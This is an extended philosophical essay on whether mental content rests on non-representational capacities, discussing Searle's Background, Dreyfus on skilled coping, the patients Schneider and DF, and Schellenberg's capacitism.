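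Recanati suspects that Searle finds this extension attractive because of an earlier doctrine. In 1969 Searle proposed that whatever a person can mean, she can express exactly in a sentence. That would be impossible if sentences left their truth conditions open and thoughts did not, but a sentence can still match a thought if both leave them open in the same way.

I think Recanati's objection to the extension is decisive against one version of it. In the argument about "cut", the meaning of the sentence stays the same while the conditions of satisfaction change. But an order to slice the grass is a different order from an order to mow it, even if the speaker uses the same words for both. Likewise, if a change in Anna's capacities changed what would make her belief true, she would then have a different belief, because one belief with one content cannot have two sets of truth conditions. Searle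 himself wrote in 1983 that an intentional state cannot exist without its conditions of satisfaction, and that the Background is not a bridge between a content and those conditions. Beyer raises the same objection to Searle's 1992 book, and calls it false or even absurd to say that content needs interpreting before it can determine anything.

Searle describes a man looking at a house who comes to assume that he is on a film set, where the buildings are only façades. The light reaching his eyes is the same, but the house looks different to him. Recanati allows that perception may have an early stage that such assumptions don't affect, but believing and wanting have no comparable stage that could stay constant. In another of Searle's examples, a Pleistocene hunter-gatherer might have had a brain state of exactly the same type as Jimmy Carter had when he wanted to run for President, but it could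 not have been that desire. The brain state stays the same, but it is a vehicle and not a content. The example therefore shows that one vehicle could have carried different contents, as one string of letters can mean different things in two languages.

A more modest thesis survives this criticism. Background capacities might help determine which content a state has, so that Anna would not have her belief about milk without them. Searle also holds this view, writing in 1992 that the existence of an intentional content requires Background abilities. The capacities would then be closer to a ground of representation than if they only interpreted a content the state already had. But the "cut" argument does not support this thesis, because that argument depends on the word's meaning staying fixed. The case of the hunter-gatherer does not support it by itself either, because he differs from Carter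 both in his abilities and in living thousands of years before the United States existed.

### The skier

Searle's other well-known argument is about physical skill. A beginner on skis may need to intend to put her weight on the downhill ski. An intermediate skier can simply intend to turn left, and an expert can intend to ski the slope. Searle generalizes that intentions tend to "rise to the level of the Background ability". He adds that the expert still shifts her weight on purpose, although she has no separate intention to shift it. In the same way, fluent speakers of English match singular nouns with singular verbs without intending to.

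In 1983 Searle argued that the instructor's rules become less and less relevant as the learner improves, rather than becoming unconscious. On his account, repeated practice gives her body abilities, presumably realized in her nervous system, that do what the rules once did. He considered this a simpler explanation than one with a growing stock of unconscious rules. He also needs it if the Background is to be non-representational, since an expert who was still following rules would have more representations than a beginner.

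The example supports the causal claim well enough, since someone who couldn't stand on skis couldn't form the expert's intention, or at least couldn't carry it out. It supports the determinacy claim less well. Searle says the Background also shapes what counts as "driving to work", and perhaps it shapes what counts as skiing a slope too. But a spectator who has never skied can tell that a man sliding down a slope on his back isn't skiing it. Her belief seems to have quite definite truth conditions, even though she lacks the skill.

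### What sort of thing is the Background?

In 1983 Searle treated the Network as a set of intentional states, many of them unconscious, and the Background as a separate set of capacities beneath them. He changed his mind in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* because he had come to think that an unconscious belief is only a brain state that can produce a conscious one. He compares the idea that the belief keeps its content while nobody is thinking of it to the idea that a bottle of poison on a shelf must be poisoning something all the time. On this view, when Anna is asleep, her belief about the milk exists only as a capacity to have a conscious thought about milk.

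The Network is therefore now part of the Background. The Network consists of the Background capacities that can generate conscious intentional states, such as those a person has because someone taught her the rules of baseball or told her that Washington was the first president. Nobody taught her rules for walking or told her that objects are solid. She leans on tables without having a belief about the solidity of objects, though she may form one if she thinks about it.

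This revision causes a problem for anyone who wants to ground mental representation in the Background. Anna's ability to think that Washington was the first president fails the test for a non-representational capacity, just as her ability to represent milk does, even if nothing in her brain has that content while she sleeps. Searle calls the whole Background non-representational, but only some of it, such as the ability to walk, passes the test. That part is still needed under his revised theses, because the thoughts that the Network generates, like any other thoughts, can be applied only with Background capacities.

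Barry Stroud raised a related worry in 1991. He found it very hard to understand what sort of thing the Background is supposed to be, and thought Searle would admit he hadn't explained it properly. Searle says that it is mental but not representational. If it includes "assumptions" and "stances" towards the world, it is easy to see why it would be mental, but these sound like representations. Connections between nerve cells don't represent anything, but if the Background consists of those, it is hard to see why it should count as mental.

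Searle's account suggests a partial reply. He says the Background consists of capacities that are manifested only when someone is acting, perceiving or thinking, which connects them with the mind without giving them contents. A person who leans on a table is committed to its solidity by leaning on it, and she doesn't need a belief that it is solid. This explanation works for tables but less well for the man on the film set, who assumes that the buildings are façades. His assumption can be true or false, and he probably acquired it because someone told him where he was, so it looks like an ordinary belief.

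Beyer draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of perception. A person who sees the front of a house anticipates that she would see a back if she walked around it. Beyer suggests that such anticipations are dispositions to form beliefs and are directed at the house in a derived sense. He therefore thinks Searle should allow that part of the Background is intentional.

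Searle also holds that the Background is biological, a set of capacities of the brain. Ratcliffe points out that the arguments for the Background do not establish this. That seems right, since the examples of the grass and the steak don't show what the capacities are made of. Ratcliffe then argues that the biological interpretation conflicts with Searle's claim that the Background includes people's acceptance of a real world independent of how they represent it. Ratcliffe takes this acceptance to involve an implicit understanding of reality, without which no objective description would be intelligible, including a biologist's description of the brain. He concludes that biology cannot describe the Background completely, because any biological description presupposes part of it.

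Searle would probably not accept the last step. He thinks there can be a theory of the Background even though every theory depends on it, just as an eye doctor can study eyes while using her own. This is a good answer if accepting that there is a real world is just an ability, like the ability to see. If it is a kind of understanding, as Ratcliffe believes, a list of the brain's causal powers might leave out what is understood. But it would then also be less obvious that this part of the Background is non-representational.

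Pierre Steiner argued in 2006 that Searle's notion of the Background cannot do the descriptive and explanatory work he gives it. Steiner proposed to make background capacities minimally representational and to take an externalist view of them, on which they depend partly on things outside the individual. Suppose someone asks why Anna takes "cut the grass" to mean mowing. Answering that she has a Background capacity to take it that way explains very little. Searle's claim about how intentions change with skill is more substantial, and it could turn out to be false. But it doesn't specify which capacities give a belief one set of truth conditions rather than another, and a theory of content would have to do that.

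### Who needs the capacities?

Beyer accepts that sentences need a Background, but he doubts that everyone who understands a sentence has to have it. He adapts a distinction the philosopher Gareth Evans made about names. The "producers" of a name know the person who bears it and can recognize her. The "consumers" have only picked up the name from others but still refer to the same person.

Suppose Anna can't tell an elm from a beech. A gardener tells her that there is an elm in the park, and she passes this on to a friend. In Beyer's terms, she knows which condition has to be met for her statement to be true, but not how to find out whether it is met. The gardener knows both, and Beyer thinks this takes practical know-how about elms, which Anna would also need to see a tree as an elm. To understand the sentence and assert it sincerely, she only needs to belong to a community that has, or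 once had, people like the gardener. Beyer argues that if everyone needed the know-how, people like Anna could never sincerely say what they had learned from others, which they clearly can.

But Anna still needs several abilities of her own, including recognizing what people are saying and knowing how to ask the gardener a question. Beyer grants that consumers need a background of social practices, which Searle could count as part of the local Background. So the two philosophers disagree more about which capacities each person must have than about whether capacities are necessary. If Beyer is right, the determinacy claim is too strong when it requires a believer to have the particular capacities that settle her belief's truth conditions, since other people's capacities could settle them.

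### The Chinese Room is a different argument

Searle is better known for arguing that running a computer program is not enough for having a mind. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass others back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. The rule book is the program, and he has carried out every step of it, so he concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. His argument relies on the principle that the formal properties of symbols do not by themselves give them meaning.

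The Chinese Room argument does not rely on the Background. Someone could accept the argument and still believe that human thoughts determine their own truth conditions without help from any capacities. Someone could also accept the Background and reject the argument, for instance because they think the right program would give a machine Background capacities. The man in the room has many such capacities. He can read English, turn pages and compare shapes, and he could not use the rule book otherwise, but these are not the capacities that would give the Chinese symbols a meaning for him.

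By itself, the Background hypothesis has only modest consequences for machines. It implies that a store of statements, however large, could not represent anything if nothing used it. Engineers who tried to give a machine common sense by writing down every assumption people make would be like the customer who keeps adding to his order. But a working machine is never just a store of statements. Searle describes a robot that uses optical sensors and a mechanical arm to move blocks on command. He objects that the robot, unlike a person, does not consciously see the block, understand the order or decide to obey, but he does not object that it lacks capacities.

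The hypothesis also doesn't require the capacities to be biological; that requirement belongs to a separate part of Searle's philosophy. But he does call them mental. If he means that only something with a mind can have them, we would have to know whether a machine has a mind before we could say whether it has a Background, and the hypothesis could not help us determine whether it has a mind.

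## Skilled action without representation

Searle's account does not make clear which capacities make up the Background. Phenomenologists, who study how things appear in experience, had already described some candidates in detail, such as the skills of handling tools and finding one's way around a room. Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued that people exercise these skills without picturing or describing a goal, and that explicit thought depends on the skills. Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, combined the two claims in a theory of *absorbed coping*. Each claim needs its own support, because a skill could involve no representation and still not be what gives thoughts their content.

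### Hammers, paintings and tennis rackets

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger observes that a carpenter who is hammering normally attends to the work rather than the hammer. To her, the hammer is simply for driving in nails, and Heidegger calls equipment used in this way "ready-to-hand". If the head comes loose, she stops and looks at the hammer as an object with certain properties, and it becomes "present-at-hand". Heidegger considers using things more basic than observing them, so he thinks philosophers are wrong to begin with a mind observing objects.

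Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) concentrates on the body. According to Kelly's *Merleau-Ponty on the Body* (2002), Merleau-Ponty coined the term "motor intentionality" for activities that essentially involve a bodily understanding of space, such as reaching for a doorknob on the way out of a room. The hand is directed at the knob, but the person doesn't have to think about where the knob is. Merleau-Ponty also held that people tend towards a "maximal grip" on their situation. For example, a visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting until she can take in both the whole and the details, without working out the best distance beforehand.

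Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, applies this idea to tennis. A beginner may try to watch the ball and keep her racket perpendicular to the court. An absorbed expert feels her arm go up and the racket move to the right angle in response to the ball, the court and her running opponent. She feels tension when the arrangement of all these is unsatisfactory, and her movement relieves it. Dreyfus says she could not represent the satisfactory arrangement even if she wanted to, and can only sense whether she is getting closer to it. He borrows an analogy from Merleau-Ponty, in which each bit of a soap film responds to local forces and the film becomes a sphere although nothing in it represents one.

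The bubble example shows that a process can reach a regular result without representing it. But it doesn't explain how a swing can be bad, because a bubble that a draught makes lopsided hasn't made a mistake. Dreyfus therefore needs a standard for the swing, and he finds it in the player's sense of tension. One objection is that sensing that one's position is off already involves representing it as off.

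Dreyfus also describes how people acquire such skills. A novice driver follows a rule, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour. With some experience, she shifts when the engine sounds as if it is racing. A competent driver on a motorway exit considers her speed and the road surface, decides she is going too fast, and then decides whether to brake. A proficient driver sees immediately that she is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. An expert simply does what is required, usually without noticing. Her experience has sorted situations into finer and finer classes, each with its own response. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. On this account, learning changes how the road looks to the driver and what it prompts her to do, rather than giving her stored descriptions of earlier bends to compare it with.

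### How thinking depends on coping

Dreyfus claims that people deliberate only when their coping is blocked, and that they can deliberate only while other coping continues. A driver who wonders whether she has missed her exit keeps steering as she thinks. *Battle of Myths* (2019) reports that he compares human experience to a building, with absorbed coping on the ground floor and conceptual thought on the floors above. He thinks that nobody can describe conceptual thought properly without understanding absorbed coping.

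The driver's case supports the causal claim, since her train of thought would end if she stopped steering while the car was moving. She could park and go on thinking, but Dreyfus could point out that sitting upright and reading a map are also forms of coping. Even so, this only makes coping a precondition of thought. To ground the thought's content, something about coping would have to make the thought about a missed exit. Masís, in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, agrees with Dreyfus that phenomenology comes before logical analysis, but finds that he struggles to explain the transition from coping to propositional thought. Masís also complains that the background becomes mysterious in Dreyfus's later work. This is a serious gap if coping is supposed to ground representation, because a theory of content has to explain the transition.

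### Schneider's nose

Merleau-Ponty supported his account with the case of Johann Schneider, a miner who fought in the German army in the First World War. *Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider* (Jensen, 2009) returns to the original reports. In June 1915, when Schneider was 24, splinters from an exploding mine wounded the back of his head. In 1916 he became a patient of the psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein in Frankfurt. They diagnosed visual agnosia, an inability to recognize objects by sight that poor eyesight doesn't explain.

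When experimenters blindfolded Schneider and asked him to point to his nose, he could not do it immediately, as people normally can. Yet in daily life he took out his handkerchief and blew his nose without visible difficulty, and he could generally do such habitual things with his eyes closed. When they asked him to draw a circle in the air, he first moved his whole body, then just his arm. He tried straight and curved lines until he recognized one as the right shape, apparently by feel, and then quickly finished the circle.

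In a passage quoted by Kelly, Merleau-Ponty describes a patient whose hand goes quickly to the place where a mosquito is stinging him, but who can find his nose on request only if he is allowed to take hold of it. Merleau-Ponty asks how the man can know where his nose is when he wants to hold it but not when he has to point to it. He answers that there are different ways of knowing where something is, and that grasping does not draw on the knowledge used in pointing. According to Jensen's summary of the case report, however, the patient, Schneider, also had trouble grasping his nose on request in the experiment, so the clearer contrast is between habitual movements and movements made to order.

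The case suggests that a person can keep many habitual movements after losing the ability to make similar movements on request. It doesn't show what guides the habitual movements. José Luis Bermúdez has proposed that grasping and pointing involve two ways of representing the same location, which would explain the dissociation without appealing to non-representational understanding.

Another problem Jensen finds is that Merleau-Ponty treats Schneider's skill with the handkerchief as motor intentionality that the injury spared, but treats his trouble with the circle as a loss of motor intentionality. Jensen prefers the second reading. Goldstein believed that the habitual and the more detached attitudes work together in healthy people. If so, Schneider's remaining skill is not simply a healthy person's skill with the thinking removed, and it is risky to infer one from the other.

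Some scientists doubt the case. Georg Goldenberg argued in 2003 that it was the product of enthusiastic researchers and a patient eager to please them. Two neurologists who examined Schneider in the 1940s could not confirm the findings. Jensen replies that Schneider may have recovered by then, and that later patients have developed similar tracing movements. His defence is reasonable, but a disputed report about one man is still weak evidence.

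### Posting a card

Patient DF provides better evidence. Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her brain and left her unable to recognize even simple shapes by sight. The Royal Society of Biology's *Unconscious Vision* contains a first-hand account of an early examination. DF could tell that a pencil was yellow, but her guesses about its orientation were no better than chance. When she then asked to see the pencil and reached for it, her hand turned to match its orientation on the way.

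Kelly quotes an experiment from a book by the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who tested this ability with a slot cut in an upright disc. They set the slot at random to 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. When DF reported its orientation, in words or by turning a second slot to match, her answers had little relation to the actual angle. But when they asked her to put her hand or a card into the slot from arm's length, she did so quite accurately. Video recordings showed that her hand began to rotate in the right direction as soon as it left the starting position.

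Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, concluded that perceiving an object's shape, size and orientation depends on different neural structures from using them to control the hand. A later comparison, *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape*, describes another patient who could tell objects of different shapes apart by sight but had trouble grasping them. This makes it less likely that the first patient could still control the hand simply because that task is easier and needs less of the damaged system. Goodale and Milner propose that a *ventral stream*, running towards the temporal lobe, serves visual perception, while a *dorsal stream*, running towards the parietal lobe, guides skilled movement.

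Kelly thinks DF has a motor intentional understanding of the slot, which consists in her capacity to act on its orientation. Her case seems to show that a person can use a feature of an object without being able to report it. But according to Schenk's *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF* (2012), the original conclusion was that her grasping relied on a separate representation of size in the dorsal stream. The two views are compatible if DF herself does not represent the slot's angle but part of her brain does, so her case cannot show that her skill involves no representation at all.

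Researchers also disagree about how much of her ability is intact. Schenk reported that the dissociation disappeared when DF could not touch the object, which suggested that touch had been correcting her grasp. Whitwell, Milner and colleagues tested this explanation in 2014 by changing the width of the object she saw while keeping the width of the object she grasped the same. Her grip still matched the width she saw, which she could not have learned by touch. She apparently needs an object to grasp, but she seems to get the size from vision. DF also has damage in both parietal lobes and difficulty with some movements towards things at the edge of her vision, so her control of action is not completely normal.

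### Can a tennis swing be satisfied?

Dreyfus accepts that actions have conditions of satisfaction, in the minimal sense that they can succeed or fail, but denies that the agent must have these conditions in mind. Searle holds that every action involves an intention in action, which causes the bodily movement and distinguishes it from one a surgeon produces with an electrode in the brain. Dreyfus replies that this leaves out a third case. An absorbed tennis player feels that the situation draws the movement out of her, but it is still her action, partly because she could stop if she wanted to.

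Searle (2005), in *The Phenomenological Illusion*, accuses Dreyfus of mistaking the way an action feels for its logical structure. Walking to the door feels different when one concentrates on it, but in both cases one succeeds only if one's intention produces the movement. Dreyfus had suggested that a swing has "conditions of improvement" that are neither propositional nor representational. Searle considers this self-contradictory:

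1. A condition is always a condition that something is the case, so it is propositional.
2. A player can meet a condition of improvement or fail to meet it, so it is a condition of satisfaction.
3. Anything that sets conditions of satisfaction is a representation.
4. So a swing that has conditions of improvement involves representation.

Searle adds that by "representation" he doesn't mean sentences or pictures in the head. This makes the third step true by definition, but it also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Dreyfus could accept the conclusion and still deny that any state of the player stands for a good swing and helps to produce one. A heart can succeed or fail at pumping, and nobody concludes that it represents blood. Searle would answer that people assign the heart its function, whereas the player's intention itself determines what counts as success. But he and Dreyfus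 disagree about whether an absorbed player has such an intention.

Searle has a stronger case when he points to ordinary behaviour. Dreyfus says that people in a lift move to a comfortable distance from one another without intending to. Searle replies that they may not plan or even notice the movement, but it is still something they do, unlike the contractions of the gut.

In *Closing the Gap*, Kelly (2005) finds a conflict in Searle's position. Searle holds that a condition can belong to a mental state's content only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness, so he can't freely add conditions that experience never reveals. Yet he cites Milner and Goodale's work as evidence that much intentionality is unconscious. If the dorsal stream's information about a slot could never become conscious, then by Searle's own principle it could not be intentional content. He might reply that only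 DF's injury keeps it from consciousness, but on Milner and Goodale's theory the dorsal stream doesn't normally produce conscious perception in healthy people either.

### McDowell on catching a frisbee

John McDowell objects to the idea that conceptual thought rests on capacities that don't involve concepts. In *Mind and World* (1994) he argued that perceptual experience can give people reasons for their beliefs only if it already involves conceptual capacities. Dreyfus attacked this view in a 2005 address to the American Philosophical Association, arguing that experts respond to situations without concepts and that reflection makes them perform worse. His best-known example is the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who could make difficult throws at speed but often threw wildly when the throw was easy and he had time to think.

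McDowell replied in 2007 that he had never claimed people reflect while they act. When a skilled person catches a frisbee, she is putting into practice a concept of something to do, namely catching it, but she doesn't have to think the words. A dog may catch the frisbee just as well, but the person can say what she is doing and consider whether it was a good idea, and McDowell thinks this ability affects the character of the action itself.

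Knoblauch's trouble doesn't refute McDowell's view, since McDowell can agree that monitoring one's arm ruins a throw. But a player's ability to describe her action doesn't prove that the concept guided it, because describing it could be an additional skill. DF's case suggests that both philosophers may be partly right. She can understand the request to post a card and say that she is posting it, so a concept may well govern what she does. Yet she turns her wrist to an angle she couldn't have named. If concepts do shape adult skill as a whole, adult skills can't serve as an independent foundation for concepts, although the skills of infants and animals still might.

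### The case for motor representations

A representation doesn't have to be conceptual. Webber (2002), in *Doing without representation*, argues that Dreyfus's arguments show at most that an action doesn't need a conceptual representation to start or govern it. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia (2014) hold that *motor representations*, which differ in format from intentions, represent outcomes such as grasping a cup and guide the movements that lead to them.

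One experiment shows why scientists think the motor system represents outcomes and not just muscle movements. Umiltà and colleagues (2008) trained monkeys to pick up food with ordinary pliers, which close when the hand closes, and with reversed pliers, which close when the hand opens. Neurons in a premotor area fired at corresponding stages of the grasp with both tools, although the hand made opposite movements. Their activity therefore tracked the goal of taking hold of the food more closely than the movement of the fingers. If this activity also helps control the movement, it is plausibly a state that is directed at an outcome and goes unsatisfied when the animal drops the food. But the correlation alone doesn't establish that the activity has this content, for the same reasons that the crude causal theory fails.

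Dreyfus offers a different picture of the brain, based on Walter Freeman's work on rabbits, to explain how it could guide a movement without any part of it representing the goal. In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", the searcher doesn't need to know where the goal is, but the person giving the clues does. Dreyfus needs an account in which no part of the brain has the clue-giver's knowledge. On Freeman's theory, learning changes the connections between neurons so that their joint activity has a kind of landscape with valleys, called *basins of attraction*. Sensory input puts the activity somewhere in this landscape, and the activity tends to move downhill, causing movements as it goes. Dreyfus compares this to a river, which flows downhill without representing the lowest point.

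He admits that such an attractor could be called a representation in a very weak sense, because it incorporates past experience and leads to action. This may concede more than he intends. A river that runs into a dam hasn't misjudged anything, but the rabbit's successes and failures have shaped its attractor landscape, and an unfamiliar smell might send its brain into the basin for the wrong object. Whether that would be a misrepresentation depends on whether the rabbit's history can set a standard of correctness, which we can't tell from the shape of the landscape. Freeman's theory counts against stored sentences, but not necessarily against every kind of content.

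### Tasks that seem to need representation

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that opponents of representation choose convenient examples, such as simple robots and the governor that regulates a steam engine. In these examples, the thing that matters is always present and acting on the system. Clark and Toribio call two other kinds of task "representation-hungry". The first kind concerns things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible. The second requires an agent to respond to a property whose instances have no simple physical feature in common.

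Anna does a task of the first kind if she decides at work to buy milk on the way home, since she can't perceive the empty fridge from there. She does a task of the second kind if she picks out her own food in a shared kitchen. Her cheese and her lemonade don't look alike, and her flatmate may have bought the same lemonade. To treat all her things in the same way, she seems to need some inner state that corresponds to their being hers. Tennis involves few such tasks, so explaining a tennis swing successfully is weak evidence that the same explanation would work for beliefs. Dreyfus could assign these tasks to the upper floors of his building, but he would then have to explain how those floors rest on the ground floor.

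Even simple movements change when the object is gone. Kelly describes a study in which people either picked up an object or mimed picking up one they remembered. In both cases they opened their hands according to its size, but they shaped their grip differently when miming. DF has trouble acting accurately after a delay, which led Milner and Goodale to suggest that delayed movements depend on representations in the ventral stream. *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream* uses her performance in posting letters to challenge this suggestion. But for her hand to match a slot she can no longer see, something has to preserve the slot's orientation, wherever that information is kept. She could hold her wrist at the right angle while she waits, but then the angle of her wrist would be standing in for the angle of the slot.

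### Rules, networks and bodies

Dreyfus used his account of skill to explain why symbolic artificial intelligence, which relies on explicit symbols and rules, had disappointed its supporters. His main target in the 1980s was the *expert system*, a program whose rules were meant to capture a specialist's knowledge. Masís mentions two early examples, DENDRAL for identifying organic molecules and MYCIN for diagnosing blood infections. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts recognize far more kinds of situation than they have words for. When an engineer asks an expert for her rules, the expert can offer only the sort that learners use, so a program that follows them will be competent at best.

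Masís illustrates what such rules can leave out with a story from Margaret Boden. During the Cold War, a computer system reported the rising moon as a threatening object on the horizon. The Americans overrode the alert after someone reflected that the Soviets had not been making particularly hostile remarks lately. The example supports the claim that explicit rules easily miss what matters, but it doesn't show that rule-based programs can never match experts. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a hand-tuned formula. This counts against Dreyfus's limit on what programs can achieve more than against his account of human skill, because Deep Blue didn't play the way he thinks people do.

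In his 2002 paper, Dreyfus discusses feedforward neural networks, in which activation passes only from input to output. After training, similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. Past examples affect the network's response, although it has no separate memory of each one. Dreyfus adds that in more brain-like networks, some units would already be active when an input arrived, much as an expert comes to a situation with expectations. That requires connections that carry over activity from earlier inputs, which a purely feedforward network lacks.

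These networks can learn to respond appropriately without a list of rules or a store of pictures, but they may still use representations, because a pattern of activations might stand for something.

Dreyfus saw a difficulty about similarity. Any two things are alike in countless ways. When a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer can say that it failed to generalize, but one could equally say that it had been sorting things by a different similarity all along. This is the problem of the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. Dreyfus thinks that people generalize alike because they have similar brains, because their bodies lead them to meet things in a similar order, and because similar results satisfy them. He therefore thought it extremely unlikely that a network without a body would learn to generalize as people do. Such networks have since learned to classify pictures and texts in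 ways that people find natural, so he was too pessimistic about that part of the task, even if he was right about skill.

Dreyfus also thinks that a living agent's own satisfaction determines whether its response is correct. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a network learns from rewards, and a researcher defines success. If Dreyfus is right, coping has a standard internal to the agent. But an agent can be satisfied with an incorrect response. For example, a driver can feel at ease with her speed on a road that has just iced over, even though she is going too fast.

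## Discriminating things as the ground of perceptual content

Dreyfus never explained how a person gets from absorbed coping to the thought that something is the case. The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg starts from a more modest capacity, the ability to tell things apart by looking, listening or touching, and tries to derive the content of perception from it. On her theory, *capacitism*, the capacities a perceiver is using and the particular things she picks out with them make up the content of her perceptual state. Because this is a claim about what constitutes content, it would, if true, explain more than the arguments from the Background or from skill.

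### Starting below representation

Alex Byrne asked Schellenberg why she had chosen capacities to discriminate rather than, for example, the capacity to know. In *Accuracy Conditions, Functions, Perceptual Discrimination* (2019), Schellenberg answers that explaining perceptual knowledge by a capacity to know would be circular, as would explaining content by a capacity to represent, such as Anna's ability to represent milk. In *The Unity of Perception* (2018), she recalls that she first built her account of perception around content and later rebuilt it around capacities.

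Schellenberg chose discrimination because she thinks nobody can perceive a thing without it. She argues that a person walking through thick foliage could not see a leaf without registering at least one difference between the leaf and its surroundings, though the person need not classify it as a leaf. Four-month-old infants and many animals can pick things out in this way, although on some accounts they lack the concepts needed to refer to those things.

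The circularity argument also constrains Schellenberg's own theory, since she must be able to say what discriminating and singling out are without mentioning content.

### Eight conditions

Schellenberg defines perceptual capacities by eight conditions, which are repeated unchanged in *What Is Explanatorily Fundamental in an Analysis of Perception?* (Schellenberg 2024). Under two of these conditions, a capacity's *function* is to discriminate and single out particulars of one type, and that type *individuates* the capacity. A particular can be an object, an event or a property-instance, such as the redness of this apple as opposed to redness in general. The capacity for red is therefore distinct from the capacity for scarlet, though a person can pick out the same flower with either. Which things belong to a type depends on the world, so a capacity for squares is for things that are square,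 regardless of what its owner takes to be square.

The *possession* condition is a counterfactual. A person has the capacity to single out things of a certain type if and only if, were she perceptually related to any such thing, she would be in a position to discriminate it and single it out. To be perceptually related to a thing, she needs good enough light, working sense organs of the right kind, and a location from which she can gain information about it. Schellenberg also assumes that the person is awake and alert, and sets aside exotic cases such as a capacity that vanishes whenever its owner is about to use it. The condition requires only that the person be "in a position to" single out the thing because she may fail to notice it if her attention is elsewhere. It uses "would" rather than "might" because Schellenberg thinks a mere possibility of success would not connect the capacity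 closely enough with the perceptual states it is supposed to constitute.

According to the *fallibility* condition, a person can employ a capacity whether or not it fulfils its function. Sam can employ her capacity to single out red when nothing red is there, much as her heart can fail to pump. According to the *asymmetry* condition, success is more basic than failure, even if the capacity fails more often than it succeeds, because its function is to single things out. The capacity must also be *repeatable*, and whenever someone employs it there must be a *physical base*, such as neural activity, and an *informational base* of subpersonal processing.

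A person can have such a capacity without ever using it. But Schellenberg holds that the capacity exists only if someone has used it successfully, so there can be no capacity for a kind of thing that has never existed.

### One surface, two capacities

Schellenberg uses an example to explain why discrimination alone does not determine what someone perceives. Raul is looking at a surface that is partly red and partly blue. He discriminates the two patches from each other whether he employs his capacity for blue, his capacity for red, or both. But he singles out the blue patch with the first capacity and the red patch with the second. What he perceives, and what he has evidence for, depends on which patch he singles out.

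So it matters what singling out is. Byrne suggested that it is just attending to something. Schellenberg disagrees, because people would then be unable to perceive anything they weren't attending to. She describes it as a precursor of referring that doesn't require concepts, and says she chose the term to avoid presupposing that perception has content. But Openshaw and Weksler take singling out to be "just a perceptual aboutness relation", and it is hard to see what else could play its role in the theory. Discriminating red from blue counts as a non-representational capacity if succeeding at it is something like sorting apples into the right crates. But that capacity doesn't determine whether Raul's state is about the red patch or the blue one. Singling out does, and if it does so by being a way of referring, the theory has explained content by a capacity to represent after all.

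Schellenberg could describe singling out by what it lets Raul do, such as reach for the red patch or follow it when it moves. That description doesn't appeal to content, but it would make his ability to act on the patch part of the ground, and she wants the ground to lie in perception alone.

### From capacities to content

Schellenberg (2017), in *In Defense of Perceptual Content*, argues from capacities to content in five steps, which in shortened form are:

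1. If a person perceives a particular thing, she discriminates it and singles it out.
2. If she does that, she is employing a perceptual capacity.
3. If she is employing a perceptual capacity, her perceptual state is repeatable and has accuracy conditions.
4. If her state has these features, it represents the thing in virtue of her employing the capacity.
5. If it represents the thing in this way, a content is part of what makes it the state it is.

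The fifth step distinguishes Schellenberg's conclusion, that the content belongs to Raul's state itself, from the much weaker claim that a theorist can describe how a surface looks to him. Such a description need not be part of his state, just as a sentence describing a painting is not part of the painting.

One awkward case for the first step comes from Fred Dretske, who imagined a person touching her nose to a large smooth wall and staring straight ahead. She sees the wall, or at least a portion of it, but doesn't seem to discriminate it from its surroundings. Schellenberg replies that the person discriminates the part of the wall on her left from the part on her right. Openshaw and Weksler point out that this isn't yet discriminating the wall, though they allow that a person might count as seeing a large thing because she sees enough of its parts.

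The argument depends mostly on the third step. Raul can employ his capacity to single out red things on this patch now, on the same patch tomorrow, or on a tomato, so his state has a repeatable element. Each time, he either singles out something red or fails to. If nothing in front of him is red, Schellenberg says, his experience is inaccurate in that respect.

Some repeatable exercises of a capacity can fail without being inaccurate. Certain immune cells can repeatedly bind to one kind of molecule and not to others. In someone with hay fever, the immune system attacks harmless pollen. Something has gone wrong, but few people would say that the immune system has misrepresented the pollen. Schellenberg grants that repeatability is only a necessary condition for content. She would add that perceptual capacities, unlike immune responses, are mental and belong to the whole person. But then her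 argument depends partly on the capacities being mental, and she needs to explain what makes a capacity mental without appealing to content.

### A cup that isn't there

Kim hallucinates a white cup on a desk. According to Schellenberg, she is employing her capacities to single out cups, white, and various shapes and textures, but *baselessly*, because nothing is there to single out. She would employ the same capacities if she saw a white cup, which is why the two experiences can seem alike to her.

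The contents still differ. When Kim sees a cup, that particular cup is part of the content, so if someone replaced it with an exact duplicate, her experience would have a different content. When she hallucinates a cup, the content has a gap where the cup would be. Schellenberg calls such content "gappy" and considers it necessarily inaccurate. She compares it to the claim that Pegasus lives in her apartment, which cannot be accurate because the name refers to nothing. Even if there happened to be a white cup on the desk exactly where Kim hallucinates one, her experience would be inaccurate on this view, although the desk would be just as it seems to her. This is because Schellenberg counts failing to make an accurate claim about the world as a kind of inaccuracy, alongside making a false one.

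It is less clear what makes Kim's state an exercise of her capacity for white rather than her capacity for red, since she is singling out neither colour. Jonathan Cohen raised a related problem about successful perception. When Dylan sees a scarlet patch, she could seem to be employing her capacities for scarlet and for red at once. Schellenberg replies that Dylan employs only the capacities she is in fact employing, and that a theory of content needn't say how anyone could know which these are. This leaves open what determines which capacities she employs. If Kim is employing the capacity for white because the cup looks white to her, the content explains which capacity she employs, and not the other way round. Schellenberg might appeal to the physical base and say that Kim's brain is doing what it does when she sees white things. But then the usual causes of a neural state would help determine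 its content, and the theory would be closer to the causal theories Schellenberg rejects.

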